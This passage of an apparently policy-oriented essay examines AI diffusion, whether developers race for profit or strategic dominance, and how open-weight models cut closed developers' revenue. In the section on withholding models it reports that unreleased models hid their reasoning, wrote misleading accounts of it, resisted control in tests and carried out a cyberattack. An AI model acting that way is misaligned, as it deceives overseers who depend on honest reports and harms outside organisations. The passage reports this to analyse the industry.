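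Ding discusses his three main cases in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). During the first Industrial Revolution, France produced many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had more people familiar with applied mechanics and became the leading economy. Between 1870 and 1913, the United States was behind Germany in science and sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. The United States still came out ahead, which Ding attributes to its wider base of mechanical engineers.

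Japan never caught up with the United States, although its productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it at one point. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* how the US policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the world's leading economy through consumer electronics and semiconductors. According to leading-sector theory, it should have. Ding argues that it didn't because it was slower than the United States to bring computers into its other industries, especially services. He partly blames the education ministry, which tried to control the software engineering curriculum from the center, while American universities set their own.

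Ding thinks the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI, since it has more institutions that can train AI engineers and closer links between universities and industry. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with the student journalist Kevin Wang (2025), he added that cloud computing makes AI models easier to adopt, but many Chinese companies still didn't use it. He recommended training more engineers through community colleges and certificates. A government that followed this advice would worry less about who currently has the best model.

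Three cases are not many, and these countries differed from their rivals in more than their engineers. Japan's stock and property markets collapsed in the early 1990s, for instance, which would have hurt it whatever its universities taught. The American case also fits badly with the history of electrification. If the United States was ahead by 1913, electric motors can't have been the main reason, because factories got most of the benefit from them in the 1920s. Mechanical engineers may still have been the reason, but through older kinds of machinery. Ding himself told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was not trying to fully explain Britain's rise. He was asking how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise.

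AI could also change what adoption requires. Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed Ding for the Economic Innovation Group, asked whether creativity might matter more than engineering this time, and Ding agreed that it could. Models that write software also do part of the ordinary engineer's job. A country with too few engineers might make up some of the shortage by running more models, which would make computing power more important to it than colleges.

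The frontier still matters in Ding's theory, because a country has to be close to new inventions to adopt them. Open-weight models that trail the best models by a few months put almost every country close enough to do so.

### How much businesses used AI in 2026

Surveys of AI adoption produce very different numbers because they count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and its headline figure counts each one equally, whatever its size. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup surveys employees, 53% of whom said in the third quarter that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). The Gallup number can be twice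 the Census one without contradicting it, because large firms employ many people and workers can use a chatbot their employer never adopted.

McKinsey asks survey respondents whether AI has had any effect on their company's operating profit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% reported an effect, and that share had stopped growing. The figure depends on what respondents believe about their own companies, and profit is hard to trace to a single cause. Even so, this survey result best supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the use of AI at work was still rising while the share reporting an effect on profit was not.

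Programming is a good place to study what happens after people adopt AI, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

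A large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller gain in total output. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, and every other task takes as long as before. If coding originally took 36% of the time needed for a release, a team can now release 30% more software. The other 64% goes on tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only about 56%. The real share may well differ from 36%, because the 180% is the top of a range and more activity is not quite the same as more speed. But any job with several steps has a similar limit, which rises only when the other steps get faster too.

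### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

People who think AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies point to how quickly the public adopted it. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix.

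Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are a poor measure of how much people use AI. Most of the 40% used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The resulting gain in labor productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an assisted hour about a quarter more productive. Computers were also expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer if adoption is measured by hours of use.

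They find similar problems in the chart and in other popular statistics. Social networks are of little use until other people join, so they start more slowly than a chatbot, and ChatGPT apparently only doubled its users in the year after it reached 100 million. The 2025 guide cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but the survey counted software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

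In the 1990s, Narayanan and Kapoor write, people waited years until they could afford a computer and an internet connection, and by then many had practiced at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

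The figures on light use date from 2024 and 2025, and the 16% of employees who use AI every day, according to Gallup, are no longer just curious. If AI came to assist half of all working hours and still made each of those hours 25% more productive, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Spread over ten years, that is more than 1% a year, a very large effect for a rich economy. A follower four months behind would still have plenty of time to catch up.

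### Whether better AI could clear its own obstacles

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with much of this. He called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, and observed in May that the economy looked much as they would expect. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

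Thompson then asked what would follow if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong and AI learned to build better AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Average economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence either way, since the economy could look ordinary until shortly before such a change.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI will turn out to be a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread, but productivity growth faded once everyone had one. The dynamo's effects lasted longer because people in many industries kept finding new uses for it. The microscope improved research. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor see AI mainly as a dynamo, while people who expect a takeoff see it as a microscope that can also design better microscopes.

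In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while announcing a new research organization, STABL. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. But self-improving AI, which the 2025 essay mentioned only briefly, is now first on their research agenda.

The restatement also treats the obstacles to adoption as things people can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people usually stop there, when they should ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make the trials faster. If so, slow adoption is partly a choice, and a government that took Ding seriously would try to speed it up. It could then get more out of the same free model than its rivals.

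AI research itself has few of these obstacles, so the argument from slow adoption will probably fail there first, if it fails at all. But Kapoor and colleagues think AI research has its own obstacle, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

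## Whether the race is then a commercial one

Even if no lead in AI can be decisive, companies and governments might still race for a decisive lead because they believe one is possible. They might also race for military or political gains far short of world domination. In either case, they would be racing for more than profit, and free models would do less to calm the race.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

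The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines a group of chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize has chosen a bad strategy. Similarly, AI developers are going fast, but that doesn't show that going fast is good for them. Grace doubts that it is, even for a selfish developer, because nobody knows whether a very capable AI would be loyal to its makers. She compares the developers to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before an enemy does, without knowing whether it is full of treasure or enemy agents.

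Grace wants to stop people from using the race as an excuse for endangering everyone else, or for giving up on an agreement to go slower. Her distinction is also a problem for the argument that open-weight models calm the race. Some developers are pursuing a decisive lead, and even a proof that no lead can be decisive would stop them only if they believed it. Until then, free models reduce the profits from winning without making a decisive lead seem any less valuable to these developers.

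A developer doesn't have to be sure of a decisive advantage to race for it. In a made-up example, a company expects to earn $1 trillion from being ahead and sees a 1% chance of a decisive advantage, which it values at $200 trillion. That chance is worth $2 trillion, twice the commercial prize. If free models cut the commercial prize in half, the total falls by only a sixth, from $3 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

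Many people at the leading companies seem to think the stakes are enormous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit this fear more freely in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Someone who thinks AI could overpower humanity is unlikely to see the competition as one for market share, even if they don't expect one company to rule the world with it.

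A government might also attack because it wrongly thought its lead was decisive, and its rival would suffer in the war even if the attack failed. The rival therefore has a reason to stay close behind, although it knows that no lead is decisive. In his Lowy Institute article, Roggeveen says the answer depends partly on how the two countries see each other. AI looks more like a race to people who think the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, than to people who see a long contest for advantage.

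Open-weight models might weaken the belief that one developer can gain a permanent lead, especially each time Moonshot matches an American model released a few months earlier. But people who expect a takeoff also expect followers to keep up until shortly before AI starts to improve itself, so they can accept that followers have kept up so far and still hurry.

### Strategic stakes without a decisive lead

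A temporary advantage in hacking, for example, has strategic value even without a decisive lead. The US government already treats access to frontier models as a military matter, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

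Within hours of the department's response, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The United States could change suppliers so easily because several of the leading developers are American. A country that ran its tax office and air defenses on one foreign company's API would be much more vulnerable, since the company or its government could threaten to cut off access. Supplying AI to such countries is therefore strategically valuable, though far from a decisive advantage.

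James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the think tank CEPA, thinks this kind of leverage is weak. AI depends on chips, mathematics, programming and data, and he sees no single chokepoint that would let one side deny it to the other. He may be right about China, which has all four, but a small country with few chips and engineers could find it very hard to replace a supplier. Open-weight models help such a country because nobody can withdraw them. They help less against a temporary military edge, because they trail the best closed models.

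### Selling the best model or keeping it

What a company does with its best model may show whether it wants revenue or a decisive lead. If it wants revenue, it should usually sell the model quickly, because an unsold model earns nothing directly and rivals may match it within months. A company seeking a decisive lead has more reason to keep the model for its own research, where competitors can't distill it.

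Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones that they have not released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Employees are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

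Mills's sources gave safety as the reason for withholding the models. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. This explanation is believable because unreleased models have already done harm, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. But it doesn't rule out a strategic motive, since a company could withhold a model for either reason. Withholding a model also doesn't stop its developer from using it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

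A company can also have ordinary reasons to withhold a model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than its best product. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It was still using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. This work could speed up research towards a takeoff, or help the company make its next product. A company that cares only about profit may also hold back a model that costs too much to run, or one that competitors would distill.

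OpenAI's handling of Astra fits a commercial motive better than a pursuit of a decisive lead. In August 2026 it slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. On September 1 it said it would soon release Astra broadly, while at first limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company set on a decisive lead could have used those risks as an excuse to keep Astra to itself, but OpenAI looked for a way to sell it. It may still have kept something better to itself.

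It would be much more revealing if a developer refused to sell a model that it had already made safe and cheap enough to sell. Mills describes no such case, but she does say that companies may keep their best models to themselves and use them in products for businesses, science and mathematics. They could then earn money from a model without letting customers question it freely, and outsiders would find its absence from the market even harder to interpret.

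### Computing power for research or for customers

A chip running an experiment can't serve customers at the same time. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, so companies have to choose between research and sales. A company that wanted only this year's revenue would give most of its chips to customers.

The leading companies spend more on developing models than on inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $4 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about 69% of the total, and $1.8 billion on inference. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% and 40%. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a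 third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

Anthropic thus seems to have given its customers a smaller share of its computing power while its sales were growing very fast. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 figures come from press reports and the 2026 figures come from the company's filing. If the comparison is right, Anthropic was prioritizing future models over current sales.

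Heavy spending on research could still be ordinary business. A drug company without a drug to sell spends nearly everything on research for commercial reasons. Z.ai, an open-weight developer that trails the leaders, put 58% of its total spending into computing for research and development in the first half of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Awesome Capital (2026) reproduces. Anthropic's share for 2025 was about 42% on the same measure. A follower can evidently spend a larger share this way than a leader, so a large research budget is weak evidence of a strategic aim.

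Knowing what the research is for would be more informative. Anthropic could be using its chips to make Claude better at accounting, or to build a system that does AI research without people. In an amended filing in November, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company clearly wants to automate research, but no published figure separates the chips it uses for that from the chips it uses to improve its products.

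Anthropic is also willing to pay extra to get computing power sooner. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, so about half was at the higher price. The company was in a hurry, but it may have been trying to serve customers who were waiting.

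### Slowing down when sales are safe

A developer racing for profit should be more willing to slow down when its customers have no better product to switch to, but one racing for power would keep going, because even a rival with no customers could gain that power first. Testing this would require a company whose sales were not at risk from competitors.

Anthropic came fairly close in 2026. On the measure in its filing, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as they had a year before. But its sales were not really safe because, as Kahn points out, its customers can leave at any time. Its revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals', though he also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. A developer may lose a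 lot of business if its models are weaker for even a few months.

OpenAI slowed down by delaying Astra while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That month, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is hard to infer a motive from either decision. Delaying a release loses sales but doesn't stop research, so a company seeking strategic power could still accept the delay. Anthropic may have declined to pause because it feared losing customers, feared losing its lead, or thought the safeguards were good enough. It has since told Mills that it delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security, which is a greater sacrifice than delaying a release.

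Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, discusses the danger of losing control over AI that builds its own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. The Council on Foreign Relations describes such a pause as an extremely complex kind of arms control. Tom's Hardware reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

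A company that feared only for its revenue would also ask for other countries to join a pause, because Chinese developers sell to many of the same customers. The request is therefore weak evidence of strategic worries. A better test would be an agreement that protected Anthropic's revenue but let a Chinese military laboratory continue. If Anthropic still refused to pause, profit would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

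### The case that it is mostly business

Lewis argues that AI is a software tool and that building it is largely a business competition. Dozens of private companies take part, market forces guide them, and he thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said in a December 2025 interview that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. Fortune (2026) quoted the remark again when the company prepared to go public.

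Sales of computing power between rivals are better evidence than remarks to journalists. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, although Google's Gemini competes with Claude. SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A company that expected the first to pass some threshold to dominate the rest would be foolish to rent its rivals the chips to get there. These deals are better evidence about the sellers than about Anthropic, which could want the chips for either commercial success or dominance, but they suggest that Google and SpaceX expect to be in business alongside their rivals for years.

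Developers' reasons for not slowing down are often commercial too. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) in September said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The plan for self-improving AI that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing also has a business explanation, although it looks like the clearest sign of a strategic race. A company could automate its research because its competitors will and because customers want the best model.

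Commercial motives are enough to explain most of what the companies did in 2026, but other motives are possible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). People who believe in that purpose may want to lead so that someone more reckless doesn't. Prestige probably matters too. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased Claude model, the company gained much admiration but no obvious new source of revenue.

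Governments have their own reasons to hurry. A White House framework from March 2026 refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance," as the historian Niall Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). In May, Trump postponed an order for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June. So even if all American developers were racing only for profit, they would be doing it under rules the government had kept loose for strategic reasons.

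## How open models reduce what closed developers earn

A good free model may do little to slow AI developers down, even if they race mainly for profit. It can greatly reduce a company's total earnings while hardly changing the reward for its next improvement, and a company deciding whether to hurry looks mostly at that reward.

### What a seller can charge beside a free model

jessicata's simple model shows how the two can come apart. Let x be the amount a developer spends on training a model, and let f(x) be what the finished model is worth to one customer for one day. More training makes a better model, so f(x) rises with x. Suppose that anyone can download an open model that cost x to train, and that a single company sells a closed model that cost more, y. The customer can have f(x) for nothing, so the closed model is worth paying for only to the extent that it is better. The most the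 company can charge is f(y) − f(x) a day. With n customers over m days, it earns nm(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model raises f(x) and so lowers the company's revenue. If the company already has model y, it earns nm(f(y) − f(x)), and training a better model, z, would raise that to nm(f(z) − f(x)). The difference is nm(f(z) − f(y)). Because f(x) cancels out, the company gains exactly as much by upgrading as it would if the open model didn't exist.

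In a simple example, a customer values an open model at 4 a day, a company's old closed model at 10 and its new one at 12. Without the open model, the company could charge 10 a day for its old model. With the open model available, it could charge only 6, so its revenue over 100 days would fall from 1,000 to 600. The new model would sell for 8 a day, or 800 in total, so upgrading would still add 200.

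Open models improve too. If an open model worth 11 comes out on day 50, nobody will pay for the old closed model from then on, and the company can charge only 1 a day for the new one.

| Open competition | Revenue with the old model | Revenue with the new model | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Worth 4 throughout | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| Worth 4, then 11 from day 50 | 300 | 450 | 150 |

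The improved open model takes away 44% of what the company earns after upgrading, but only 25% of the gain from upgrading. It reduces the gain only because it is better than the old closed model. An open model worth 10 on day 50 would have left the gain at 200, and one worth 12 would have cut it to 100.

In the example, each day the company delays its upgrade costs it 2, the difference in price between its two models. This is true in all three rows of the table until day 50. The daily cost falls to 1 only after the open model has overtaken the old closed one. As long as open models stay behind what a developer already sells, they don't reduce what it can earn by hurrying.

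Total revenue matters more to whoever pays for the training. Suppose the old model cost 500 to train and the new one costs 100. Once the company has spent the 500, it will spend another 100 to earn 150 more. But it will then have spent 600 to earn 450, and an investor who foresaw this would not have funded it. Open models may therefore slow developers down mostly by deterring investors, as Lambert expects, and this takes longer to affect a company that already has the money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock market listing and still had $131 billion of it.

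### What the simple model leaves out

jessicata assumes a single closed seller, identical customers and no cost of running a model. All three assumptions affect how much an open model can take.

In reality there are several closed sellers. If two of them had equally good models, each would undercut the other until the price was close to zero, with or without a free model. And if a rival were giving away a closed model worth 11, an open model worth 4 would make no difference. Some of the damage blamed on open models may therefore come from competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. jessicata answers that models are good at different things, so each company can be the only real seller in its own niche. Usage data from Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, provide some support for this. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025)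 found that models differ in kind as well as in quality, and that the leading models and developers change often.

Customers also differ in how much they gain from a better model. A company that sorts customer emails may gain nothing from the best model on the market, while a company that designs chips may gain a great deal. When a good free model appears, a closed developer can give up the first customer and charge the second as much as before. Prices alone therefore don't show how much revenue open models have taken from closed developers.

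Ignoring running costs matters fairly little for closed models, but more for open ones. Serving customers cost Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in its filing. But if running the open model in the example costs the customer 2 a day, the customer gains only 2 from it instead of 4, and the closed developer can charge 8 for its old model instead of 6. An open model that needs a lot of hardware therefore reduces closed developers' earnings by less than its test scores suggest.

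### How much cheaper open models are

OpenRouter sends software developers' requests to more than 500 models, open and closed. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Nagle and Yue found that open models there cost about 16% as much as closed ones between May and September 2025, weighted by usage. Competition among hosts explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter and competed on price and speed, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Demirer and colleagues found a larger gap between models of the same measured intelligence, with open ones 90% cheaper.

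The price gap between open and closed models doesn't seem to be closing. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's catalog, compares 358 models released between May 2023 and November 2026. The median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open one, and that ratio did not change measurably over the period. The analysis doesn't account for model quality or usage, so it is weak evidence. Still, if open models were forcing closed developers to match their prices, the ratio should have fallen by now.

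The best open models are no longer especially cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models released eighteen months apart. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers sent to R1, while OpenAI charged 27 times as much, $15, for o1-preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was far closer in price to its American rivals.

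Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer. K3 used about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, while the median for other models was 63 million. The total cost of running those tests better indicates what a customer would pay for finished work.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of running the tests |
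|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure, but it was also slightly less capable and ran at half the speed. The cheapest model in the table is closed. A customer who wanted to save money in July could have switched from Claude to Grok, which is also closed.

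By the autumn, closed models were often cheaper than open models of the same quality. The software company Village ranks models by capability and estimated cost per task. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that in June an open model was the strongest available at 41% of the budgets it considered. By the end of October, that share had fallen to 3%. Closed developers may still have earned less than they would have without competition, if they kept their customers by selling them more capability for the same money.

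### Who has switched

Usage on OpenRouter has changed much more than prices. Nagle and Yue found that open models handled about 21% of tokens in mid-2025. By June 2026 their share was 69%, according to the investor Tunguz. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report that Chinese open models alone rose from 4.5% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026.

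Open models earn a smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are much cheaper. They brought in only about 4% of revenue on OpenRouter in 2025. In one week that September, closed models earned $4.2 million there and open ones $142,000. If open models still cost about a sixth as much in June 2026, their 69% of tokens would have brought in roughly a quarter of the revenue. If the rest of the market looked like OpenRouter, that would be a large loss for closed developers in a single year.

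OpenRouter's usage probably doesn't reflect the wider market. It handled just under 1% of that market in 2025, and it exists to make switching between models easy, so it attracts people who want to switch. Most large companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and three closed providers still make most of those sales. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found in August that open models were far from normal in large companies, except in a few areas such as highly regulated industries. An executive at the software company SmartBear said his team was still working out which requests it could send to an open model to save money. PwC's chief AI engineer said that clients constantly asked about open models, but he didn't yet see them in use at scale.

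The House committee chairs' report of November 2026 gives the most detailed picture of companies that have switched. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes its case studies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer recognized the Moonshot model.

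DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a non-trivial way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. That threshold is low, so the 25 families could still account for only a small part of DoorDash's AI spending. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of these models doesn't appear in any developer's sales figures, although it may well have replaced purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI.

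The committees' broadest figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of lost sales, because a download by a student trying a model once counts as much as a download by Airbnb. The chairs also have a policy to promote. Their recommendations, listed in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would send some customers back to American closed developers, unless an American open model was good enough for them.

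Open models may also become more restricted. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and RedMonk notes that Moonshot released K3 on stricter terms than K2. The House Homeland Security Committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. In jessicata's model, a license fee has the same effect as a running cost. If Airbnb had to pay Alibaba 2 a day for Qwen, a closed developer could charge Airbnb 2 a day more.

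### Why customers pay more than they seem to need to

In jessicata's model, nobody pays for a closed model when a free one is better. Nagle and Yue checked whether real customers behave this way and found that many don't. They matched daily OpenRouter data on each model's price and use, from May to September 2025, with scores from public tests. Then they identified closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open model available at the time, and simulated what would have happened if everyone using those closed models had switched to the better open one.

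In Nagle and Yue's simulation, average prices would have fallen by more than 70% if customers had moved from closed models to open ones. Customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of their spending there. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market, based on a market size of $35.1 billion from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. With other estimates of the market's size, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. When they simulated the opposite move, from open models to closed ones, they found gains of at most $1.23 billion.

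If these numbers are right, most of what closed developers earned in 2025 did not depend on having a measurably better model. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may trust a familiar brand, avoid foreign models or find it hard to switch, but their data can't separate these explanations.

Another, less surprising explanation is that the tests missed what customers were paying for. Anthropic took about 62% of OpenRouter's revenue in one week of September 2025. Many of its customers use Claude to work on large software projects, but the tests in the study covered science questions, general knowledge, programming puzzles and people's preferences between chatbot answers. A model can do well on all of these and still work badly on a large codebase. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about qualities they didn't measure, so the $24.8 billion is best read as the value of everything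 the tests left out, some of which will be waste.

Later events suggest that part of it was waste. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter more than tripled within about a year, so many customers evidently had no lasting reason to avoid them. DoorDash told the House committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, though the most deeply embedded uses could take up to six months. Moving away from a closed model may be no harder. But if Village is right that a closed model is now the best buy at nearly every budget, the same simulation would probably find much smaller savings today.

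### What closed developers earn and what investors think they are worth

Closed developers' revenue has grown rapidly while open models have improved. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than it earned in the first half of that year.

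Open models may still have taken some revenue from Anthropic, which might have grown even faster without Moonshot and Alibaba. But revenue in jessicata's model is the number of customers times the price, so it still rises by 80% if the number of customers triples while the price falls from 10 to 6. A developer deciding how much to invest looks at what it can earn in the coming years, and a shrinking share of a fast-growing market can be worth more every year.

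Profits are less impressive than revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, which leaves out some costs. The amended filing that Rijo reported on shows an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter. Both companies spend heavily on future models, so these figures are weak evidence of whether open models have reduced the profit on current ones.

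Customers have started to examine what they spend on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that, according to an AI consultant, one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating." Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the following quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a closed rival model, OpenAI's Astra.

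*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues that open models have caught up with closed ones and that training a large model no longer gives a company lasting protection from competitors. Investors still funded Anthropic at rising valuations, which Grogan lists as $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. He thought these valuations were inflated, partly because cloud companies invested in Anthropic and got much of the money back as payment for computing.

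Eight months later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19. That is more than four times the valuation Grogan had considered inflated. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but Fortune reported that by December 4 they were trading about 45% above that price.

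Investors can be wrong, and a share price doesn't show which future they are paying for. Some may expect Anthropic to keep selling a slightly better model than Moonshot's at a good profit. Others may expect its models to become far better than Moonshot's. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business depends on building AI that improves itself, which fits the second expectation better. In jessicata's terms, these investors are betting that f(z) will soon be so large that the value of the free model hardly matters. If that is why they bought the shares, cheap open models will not reduce the money available for racing until investors stop believing in self-improving AI.

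### Who keeps the value when models are alike

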